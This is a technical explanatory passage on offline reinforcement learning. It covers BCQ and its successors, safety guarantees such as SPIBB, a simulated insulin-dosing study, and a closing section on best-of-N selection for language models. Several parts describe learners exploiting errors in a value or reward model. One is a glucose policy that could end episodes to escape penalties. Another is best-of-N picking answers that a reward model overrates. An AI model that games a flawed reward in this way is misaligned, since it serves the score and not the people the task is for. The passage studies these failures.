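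In the three-action state, τ = 0.5 gives the average recorded value, 1. With τ = 0.9, V is 5, and with τ = 0.99 it is about 9.2, close to B's value of 10. C's false value of 20 has no effect because C never appears in the calculation. Raising τ moves the estimate from the behaviour policy's average towards the value of the best recorded action, much as raising the number of candidates does in BCQ.

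IQL obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(h × (Q(s,a) − V(s))). With h = 0.5, the policy would choose B 94% of the time, the same as under KL-control with c = 2.

This doesn't guarantee that the final policy takes only recorded actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) that the policy network usually outputs a single bell-shaped distribution. As in the driving example, if the good actions lie at both ends of the range, the best fit falls between them.

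In one test, a car starts between two goals and earns the same reward for reaching either one in time. The best action is always full throttle in one direction or the other, and the data contain about as many trips to the left as to the right. IQL scored 15.7 out of 100 on the full data, but 100 when the trips to the left were removed. BCQ scored 88 on the full data, which is some evidence for choosing among sampled actions, even with BCQ's imperfect behaviour model.

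Choi and colleagues found a related failure with values learned by IQL. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, weighted imitation produced good policies, but an actor trained to move towards higher Q-values, with a penalty for leaving the data, failed at the same nominal setting. Keeping unrecorded actions out of the targets was evidently not enough when training the actor could still shift it towards those actions afterwards.

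The one-step method described earlier, which improves on the behaviour policy only once, is simpler still. Its target is

r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action recorded in the next state.

These estimates correspond to IQL with τ = 0.5. If reaching a goal takes the correct turn at three junctions in a row, and the behaviour policy turns correctly a tenth of the time at each, the goal adds only a thousandth of its value to the estimate at the first junction, before discounting. Small errors can easily hide this difference.

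Benchmark results fit this explanation. BAIL, which imitates the best recorded actions without repeated improvement, averages 71.6 on the robot data in Chen and colleagues' comparison, close to IQL's 76.9. On the two large ant mazes, where a learner has to join parts of many routes, BAIL scores 0.0 and 8.3, while IQL scores 39.6 and 47.5.

### Choosing among candidates from diffusion models

Chen and colleagues return to BCQ's basic method of sampling actions from a behaviour model and choosing among them by Q-value, but replace the VAE with a diffusion model. They train a network to predict the random noise added to a recorded action, given the state and the noisy action. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps (15 in their main results). Such a model can produce "left" and "right" as separate clusters with few actions in between.

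SfBC (selecting from behaviour candidates) draws a set of actions from a diffusion model of the behaviour policy and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(αQ). With α near 0 it imitates the behaviour policy, and with a very large α it takes the highest-valued candidate, as BCQ does. Unlike BCQ, it has no perturbation network. In most of the paper's experiments, the diffusion model did clearly better than a VAE or a bell-shaped distribution used in its place, especially on data from a mixture of policies.

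SfBC also changes the training target. For step n of a recorded episode, it uses

Rₙ = rₙ + γ max(Rₙ₊₁, Vₙ₊₁),

where Rₙ₊₁ is the target for the next step of the same episode and Vₙ₊₁ is the current policy's estimated value there. If following the rest of the record gives 5 and the policy's estimate is 9, the target uses 9. If the estimate is 3, the target uses the 5. A reward at the end of a long route can therefore reach the first step in one pass, instead of moving back one step per update. Without this change, SfBC did worse in the medium and large mazes, but it mattered less on the other robot tasks.

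The table gives the published scores for BCQ and several alternatives.

| Method | Average on nine robot datasets | Two large ant mazes | Car with two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 51.9 | 6.7 and 2.2 | 88.0 |
| CQL | 63.9 | 15.8 and 14.9 | 42.3 |
| BAIL | 71.6 | 0.0 and 8.3 | 52.0 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 39.6 and 47.5 | 15.7 |
| SfBC | 75.6 | 59.3 and 45.5 | 100.0 |

SfBC's lead on the car task is the least surprising result, because Chen and colleagues designed the task to need a policy that can represent two separate choices. On the ordinary robot data, IQL, which uses no candidates, does slightly better. BCQ's low scores are partly due to its old default settings, as the reruns of the kitchen tasks showed. In the mazes, both the new target and the diffusion model contribute to SfBC's advantage, so the table can't show the effect of the candidates alone.

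Diffusion models can also shape the Q-values directly. The method in *SMAC* trains the Q-network so that its slope follows the slope of the recorded actions' log-probability:

∇Q(s,a) ≈ α(s) × ∇ log β(a|s),

where both slopes are with respect to the action and a diffusion model estimates the right-hand one. Away from the data, the values then slope back towards recorded actions. In the driving example, a command between the left and right turns would have a value that rises towards one of the turns, and an actor following that slope would end up near something a driver had done. The diffusion model also takes account of how well each recorded episode went, so the slope favours actions from successful episodes.

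*SMAC* mainly studies what happens when a policy trained offline starts to collect new data. Policies from CQL, IQL and TD3+BC often got worse at first when standard online training began, even in tests where the offline dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy. With the slope-matching rule, the transition was smooth on all six tasks. On four of them, it reduced the total reward lost during online training by 34% to 58% compared with the best alternative.

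Like BCQ, EMaQ and SfBC sample actions from a behaviour model and use Q-values to choose among them. They also keep BCQ's restriction to sampled actions in the training targets, but drop the perturbation network and the VAE with its clipped latent vectors. BCQ's penalty for disagreement between Q-networks is more widely used, appearing as the minimum in SAC-N and as Zhang and colleagues' lower bound.

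## Whether the restriction makes a learned policy safer

Keeping to recorded actions sounds like a safety rule, but whether it works as one depends on what "safer" means. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Three meanings matter for BCQ:

- *No dangerous trials in training.* The learner never tries an action on a patient or a machine to find out what it does.
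- *No worse than the behaviour policy.* Once deployed, the learned policy gets at least as high an average return as the people or programs that made the record.
- *No harmful acts.* The policy avoids certain outcomes, such as dangerously low blood sugar, however much reward it would gain by risking them.

Offline algorithms avoid dangerous trials during training because they do not act while they learn. This is as true of DDPG trained offline as it is of BCQ, so BCQ's restriction adds no safety during training. Choosing settings such as Φ or the number of candidates can still involve trials. Researchers usually choose these settings by running several policies in a simulator, and doing the same on patients would be dangerous.

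The restriction could help a learned policy earn more reward than the behaviour policy and do less harm, but a policy that earns more reward can also do more harm.

### A test on simulated diabetes patients

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, trained BCQ to set the background insulin dose for people with type 1 diabetes. They used an FDA-approved simulator with 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults. The behaviour policy was a PID controller, a standard device that sets the dose from the current distance to a target, the accumulated past distance and the latest change. They tuned the controller to each patient and added noise to vary the data. Each patient's batch held 100,000 transitions, or 208 days of data. The researchers left BCQ's settings at their published values, because tuning them would have meant experimenting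 on the patient.

They then ran each policy for simulated ten-day periods. The healthy glucose range is 70 to 180 mg/dl, and a run failed if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000.

| Method | Time in healthy range | Time below it | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| TD3+BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| PID controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| SAC variant trained online | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

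BCQ kept patients in the healthy glucose range for about an hour more per day than the controller did. It also raised the time with low glucose from about 6 minutes a day to 14. That is well within the clinical limit of 4% of the day, or 58 minutes, but low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose.

Emerson and colleagues gave each blood glucose reading a risk score and used its negative as the reward. By their formula, a reading of 60 has a risk of about 38 and a reading of 250 a risk of about 18. A policy therefore gains reward if it causes one extra reading of 60 but prevents three readings of 250.

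The results also differed by age. Among adolescents, BCQ raised the time with low glucose from 0.1% to 1.6%. Among children, it lowered that time from 1.7% to 1.2%, but its total reward was worse than the controller's. Which did better on reward overall is unclear. BCQ has the better published total, at −41,034 against −49,077, but the average across the three equally large age groups is about −39,600 for BCQ and −39,200 for the controller.

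The study included no unrestricted offline learner, so it can't show how much the restriction contributed. The online algorithm's failures don't isolate the restriction's effect, because that algorithm also used a different kind of network and learned from its own trials.

### The argument for the restriction

The case for BCQ as a safety measure rests on four premises:

1. An unrestricted learner favours actions whose effects nobody recorded.
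2. Its own value estimates give no warning, because they rise as its results get worse.
3. The restriction removes those actions from its choices.
4. The recorded actions are acceptable to repeat.

Without the last premise, we can conclude only that the policy takes no untried actions. Whether that makes it less harmful depends on what is in the record.

### Untried actions and careful operators

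An unrestricted learner doesn't always favour untried actions. TD3 and QR-DQN learned good policies from varied data without being constrained to stay close to it, so one could argue for collecting varied data instead of restricting the learner.

Collecting varied data is least practical where safety matters most, because the data would have to include dangerous actions. People also tend to avoid certain actions for good reasons. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible doses are dangerous, and that physicians never use those 5 or 15 harmless ones. If a learner overrates one of the untried doses at random and picks it, the chance that it is dangerous is 25%, compared with 5% for a dose picked at random from all 100.

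By the same reasoning, the restriction can make a learned policy less safe if the operator was reckless. In Chenreddy and Delage's example of a wearing machine, a risk-seeking operator delays replacement to save money, so the records contain many breakdowns and few early replacements. A learner that keeps to the recorded actions may not be able to choose early replacement, which is the safe choice.

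The first premise is therefore strongest for narrow records made by careful people. Many medical records are like this, which favours BCQ.

### What the value estimates reveal

In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, DDPG trained on expert data learned a policy that failed. Its value estimates diverged upward, so anyone who judged the policy by them would have thought it excellent.

Impossible Q-values can reveal that something is wrong, but estimates can also look normal while the policy is bad. In the diuretic study, no return can exceed 100, so a Q-value of 600 would be an obvious error, but a Q-value of 90 for a treatment worth 70 would pass this check. Many passive agents in the tandem experiments also failed without strong overestimation. The second premise is therefore too strong as it stands, because estimates don't have to rise as results get worse.

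A separate way to evaluate the policy is to weight the recorded episodes, as Lee and colleagues did in the diuretic study. This needs records that match the policy's decisions, which become scarce over long episodes. If the policy has an independent one-in-two chance of agreeing with the physicians each day, it matches every day of an eight-day stay in one case out of 256. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that such weighting methods need exponentially more data as the task gets longer. If the policy takes an action that nobody took, no records will match its decisions.

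Restricting the policy makes this kind of evaluation easier, because the policy's actions resemble recorded ones. The results can still be unreliable, though. In Frost and colleagues' insulin study, the estimated returns were too high.

### Copying the behaviour policy where data are scarce

BCQL's exact rule removes every unrecorded action, but BCQ's behaviour model can still generate some, as in the driving example. The exact rule also keeps actions recorded only once or twice, whose outcomes may have been lucky.

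Laroche and colleagues handle scarce records differently in their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). It assumes that the behaviour policy is known, as when an engineer wrote it. The user sets a minimum number of records, m. If a state-action pair has fewer than m records, the learned policy must give that action the same probability as the behaviour policy did. It can move the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest Q-value among those with at least m records.

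An invented state shows the effect with m = 10:

| Action | Behaviour policy | Records | Estimated value | SPIBB's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | 4 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30 | 7 | 95% |
| C | 15% | 15 | 6 | 0% |
| D | 5% | 5 | 20 | 5% |

D has the highest estimate but too few records, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 5%, the same as under the behaviour policy. Even if the estimate is wrong, D can do no more harm in this state than it did under that policy. BCQL would take D every time, whereas discrete BCQ would never take it because D is only a tenth as likely as A.

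Unlike BCQL's guarantee of matching the behaviour policy, SPIBB's allows for random outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's true return falls short of the behaviour policy's by at most

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √[(2/m) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − predicted gain.

Here V is the highest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the predicted gain is the improvement over the behaviour policy in the batch problem. A larger m strengthens the guarantee but lets the learner change the probabilities of fewer actions.

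Like the earlier bounds, this one is too loose to certify a real policy. One of the test problems is a five-by-five grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With m = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound's first term is about 181. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each pair that the learner may change.

The experiments are more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random batches for the grid and trained a policy on each. They reported the average result and the average over the worst 1% of runs, which matters more for safety. The behaviour policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Plain Q-learning on the batch beat the behaviour policy on average, but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, even with large batches, because of rare actions whose one or two records happened to turn out well. SPIBB's worst runs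 scored at least as well as the behaviour policy, with slight exceptions when both m and the batch were very small.

Another cautious method, which planned for the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, failed in a different way. It learned to ignore the goal and keep the agent in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful.

"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also combines SPIBB with DQN to steer a simulated helicopter, using 10,000 to 30,000 transitions and estimated counts instead of exact ones. Over 300 runs, unrestricted DQN did much worse than the behaviour policy on average, and its worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible score. With m at 8 or more, SPIBB beat the behaviour policy even in its worst tenth of runs. These results support the first premise and show that a restriction can keep a neural-network policy from becoming worse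 than the one it replaces. However, the theorem doesn't cover this version, and SPIBB's restriction is stricter about scarce data than BCQ's.

Hospitals rarely know their physicians' policy exactly. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that SPIBB can use an estimate of the behaviour policy and still have a guarantee relative to the true one, and reports little loss of performance in tests. This partly answers the objection about imperfect behaviour models, although SPIBB with an estimated policy did badly in the 2020 test problem with a rare transition. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed minimum with a gradual rule. The less certain the estimates are, the less the policy may change, which permits more improvement while keeping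 a guarantee.

All these guarantees concern average return. A policy that helps 99 patients a little and badly harms the hundredth can satisfy them.

### Drift into unrecorded states

A policy can repeat recorded actions and still reach a state the record doesn't cover. This can happen by chance, or because people intervened during data collection. Suppose a safety driver takes over whenever a test car drifts towards the kerb, and the log stops at that moment. The log includes the actions that led towards the kerb but not the driver's correction. A policy that repeats those actions will reach the kerb with no safety driver and no recorded action to follow.

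*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in a small grid where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. The recorded episodes ended early if the agent touched the lava. Behaviour cloning failed, although it copied only recorded actions. A pessimistic learner reached the key because it gave the lowest possible value to whatever came after the end of a short episode, and so preferred routes where the recorded episodes continued.

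Li and colleagues call this preference a *survival instinct*, an incentive to stay within the data over the long run. They prove that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms have it if some good policy can stay within the data. One of these algorithms is the filtered method that Liu, Agarwal and colleagues developed in 2020 from their criticism of BCQL.

Their proof doesn't cover BCQ, whose restriction applies to one action at a time. BCQ steers the policy towards familiar states only by lowering scores when its two Q-networks disagree. If both networks overrate an unfamiliar state, nothing in the algorithm steers the policy away from it. The third premise therefore holds well for single actions, but only weakly for the states that a series of actions leads to.

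### Harmful actions in the record

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because records contain mistakes. Emerson and colleagues tested how much the quality of the record matters by replacing the best-tuned controller with the one that ranked twentieth, using TD3+BC rather than BCQ. The learned policy cut the time with low glucose by 4.7 percentage points compared with the poor controller. But it was still unsafe, because that time was 8.1 points higher than when TD3+BC learned from the best controller, and this increase alone is twice the clinical limit.

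One remedy is to label harm separately from reward. Each recorded transition then has a *cost*, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the learner must

maximise expected total reward, with expected total cost at most κ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark of 38 tasks with simulated robots and cars. They tested several methods, including BCQ-Lag, a version of BCQ that estimates both future reward and future cost, then subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. The weight rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

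They published detailed results for 23 representative tasks, averaged over three cost limits. In the following table, a cost of 1 is at the limit, and the normalised reward is in brackets.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium robots | BulletSafetyGym robots | MetaDrive cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 2.88 (0.41) | 3.70 (0.70) | 1.01 (0.51) |
| Cloning of all episodes | 2.30 (0.34) | 3.35 (0.57) | 2.09 (0.49) |
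| Cloning of safe episodes only | 0.60 (0.27) | 0.84 (0.48) | 1.20 (0.20) |

BCQ-Lag kept within the cost limit on only 7 of the 23 tasks. In both robot suites it incurred more cost than plain cloning of the whole record, which uses no cost information. On a running task with a speed limit, its cost was 18 times the cost limit. Cloning only the safe episodes kept within the cost limit on 19 of the 23 tasks but earned lower rewards.

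This is strong evidence against treating BCQ's restriction as protection from harmful acts. The record held both safe and unsafe episodes, so BCQ could choose unsafe actions, some of which brought high rewards. The cost estimate was supposed to exclude them, but Liu, Guo and colleagues report that methods based on Q-learning struggle to estimate costs accurately. Even a small error can remove the protection. If the limit is 20, the true cost is 25 and the estimate is 18, the weight keeps falling although the policy is over the limit. Taking the best-scoring candidate makes this worse, because it favours actions whose cost the network underestimates, just as it favours those whose reward the network overestimates.

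Choosing what goes into the batch seems to work better than correcting the values afterwards. Li and colleagues took 16 of the SafetyGymnasium datasets, deleted every transition with a cost, and trained ATAC, an ordinary pessimistic algorithm, on the rest. ATAC kept within the cost limit on 9 of the 16, compared with 7 for the best specialised algorithm for each task, excluding cloning.

Training only on safe data doesn't ensure safe behaviour. On four tasks in which a robot moves in circles, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, although no transition in its batch had any cost. A policy cloned from safe episodes reached 3.25 times the limit on one driving task. Both results are consistent with drift, in which small departures from the data lead the policy to states the data doesn't cover, but neither study tests this explanation.

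The constraint also limits only the average, so a car that has no collisions on nine trips and ten on the tenth meets a limit of one per trip. *V-OCBF* (2025) instead uses offline data to learn a separate safety filter that can overrule the policy. The filter is learned from the same record, so gaps in that record are likely to affect how well it identifies dangerous states too.

### Learning from a wrong reward

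Recorded actions may also be unacceptable when the learner combines them to pursue the wrong goal. In the glucose study, every ordinary reward was zero or negative, so a policy could have avoided further negative rewards by pushing the patient's glucose to an impossible level, which ended the episode. Emerson and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 to prevent this, but some loopholes of this kind are harder to foresee.

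A restriction limits what a learner can do in pursuit of a wrong reward. In KL-control, for instance, a penalty for unlikely words kept chatbots from collecting reward with nonsense. Li and colleagues tested this protection in an extreme form by replacing the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained five offline algorithms, not including BCQ, on these datasets and evaluated the resulting policies by the true reward.

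These are some of the scores for Hopper on D4RL's medium data, from one policy, and its medium-replay data, from many.

| Data and algorithm | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium, IQL | 44.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Medium-replay, ATAC | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium-replay, CQL | 15.0 | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

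On the medium data, ATAC scored twice as high as the recorded behaviour even when it was trained on the opposite of the true reward. Its robot stayed upright for about 998 of 1,000 steps, against 457 for the recorded behaviour. A fall ends a Hopper episode, so the longest recorded episodes are also the best ones. A pessimistic learner that tries to stay within the data has to keep the robot upright, and on this dataset that nearly always means hopping forward.

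Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a helpful bias of this kind. The bias is weaker in the medium-replay data, which show more ways of staying upright, including slow and clumsy ones, and a wrong reward did much more damage there. HalfCheetah can't fall, and all its recorded episodes last 1,000 steps, so episode length can't help guide the policy. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 75.2 with the true reward to 42.4 with the negated one. Varied data make false value estimates less likely but can leave the policy more exposed to a wrong reward.

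These results are remarkable, but they depended on two forms of help that a real user might not have. For the wrong-reward tests, the researchers removed the transitions in which Hopper fell, so that falling would count as leaving the data. They also chose some settings separately for each dataset and reward by running the policies in the simulator. BCQ may have less of this protection than ATAC because it is less pessimistic about unfamiliar states.

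The same restriction also preserves harmful habits. Li and colleagues warn that offline learners can pick up racial or gender biases from the data, and that new reward labels won't easily correct them. Suppose a hospital gave an effective drug to only 10% of the women who needed it. When there are two actions, discrete BCQ's usual threshold rules out any action taken less than 23% of the time, so the learned policy would withhold the drug from all of these women, even with a perfect reward. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) brings human feedback into offline learning for insulin dosing. Such feedback may help with a badly chosen reward, but it can't supply outcomes for treatments that nobody gave.

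### Choosing the best of N answers from a language model

Systems built on language models often select answers the way BCQ selects actions. In *best-of-N* sampling, the language model generates N answers to a prompt, a *reward model* predicts how good each one is, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The language model corresponds to BCQ's behaviour model, and the reward model to its Q-network. The system doesn't adjust the answers after sampling them, so the closest match is BCQ with Φ = 0, or EMaQ.

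The restriction works the same way when a system uses a reward model to choose among answers sampled from a language model. With ten samples, the system will rarely return an answer that the language model almost never writes. As the number of samples grows, this protection weakens and errors in the reward model matter more.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the quality of the chosen answer depends on N. They compare best-of-N with some better way of answering, and bound how far it falls short by a constant times

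R × C × log(R/ε)/N + ε√N.

R is the highest possible reward. C measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the language model does. ε is the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers. As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer, and the second term rises because the sample is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

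For illustration, take R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leave out the constant and the logarithm:

| N | Risk of missing good answers | Risk from reward errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N here is about 160. At 10,000 the bound guarantees nothing, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

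A reward model with a typical error of 0.01 can do this much damage if the error is concentrated on a rare answer. Suppose the model is perfect except on one worthless answer, which it scores at 1 instead of 0 and which the language model writes once in 10,000 attempts. The average squared error is 1/10,000, so its square root, ε, is 0.01. The chance of drawing that answer is 0.1% with ten samples and 63% with 10,000, and when it is drawn, no other answer can score higher. Similarly, the average error over recorded actions can be small even when a rare action has a false value.

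Huang and colleagues also prove that such losses occur in some problems, so the rising term isn't just a weakness of the proof. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. This is close to the second premise of the argument for BCQ, because the learned score didn't reflect the decline in the answers.

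Their alternative borrows pessimism from offline reinforcement learning. It limits how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the language model, and it sets this limit separately from N. In BCQ, as in best-of-N, the number of candidates controls both the amount of sampling and this limit. With a limit of about 100 times, the worthless answer above would have at most about a 1% chance of selection, however many samples the system drew. They prove that beyond a certain number of samples, drawing more can't push the quality below a guaranteed level. In their experiments, performance stayed essentially steady or improved as N grew.

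The main limit of the analogy is that best-of-N involves no bootstrapping. The reward model learns from people's judgements or other labels, and its training targets don't contain its own estimate of a later state. One overrated answer therefore can't inflate the scores of other answers step by step, as the unrecorded action did in the one-state example. Best-of-N has only the problem that remains after training, when a policy compares estimates and picks one that is too high, so it has no counterpart to BCQ's restriction on training targets.

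Developers also aren't limited to a fixed batch. They can have the language model write more answers, collect labels for the ones that the reward model overrates, and retrain the reward model on those labels. This provides the correction that offline learning lacks, though finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers may take many labels.

The fourth premise is no more reliable for language models than for hospitals. An answer that a language model is likely to write can be false or harmful, and best-of-N will return it if the reward model scores it highest.
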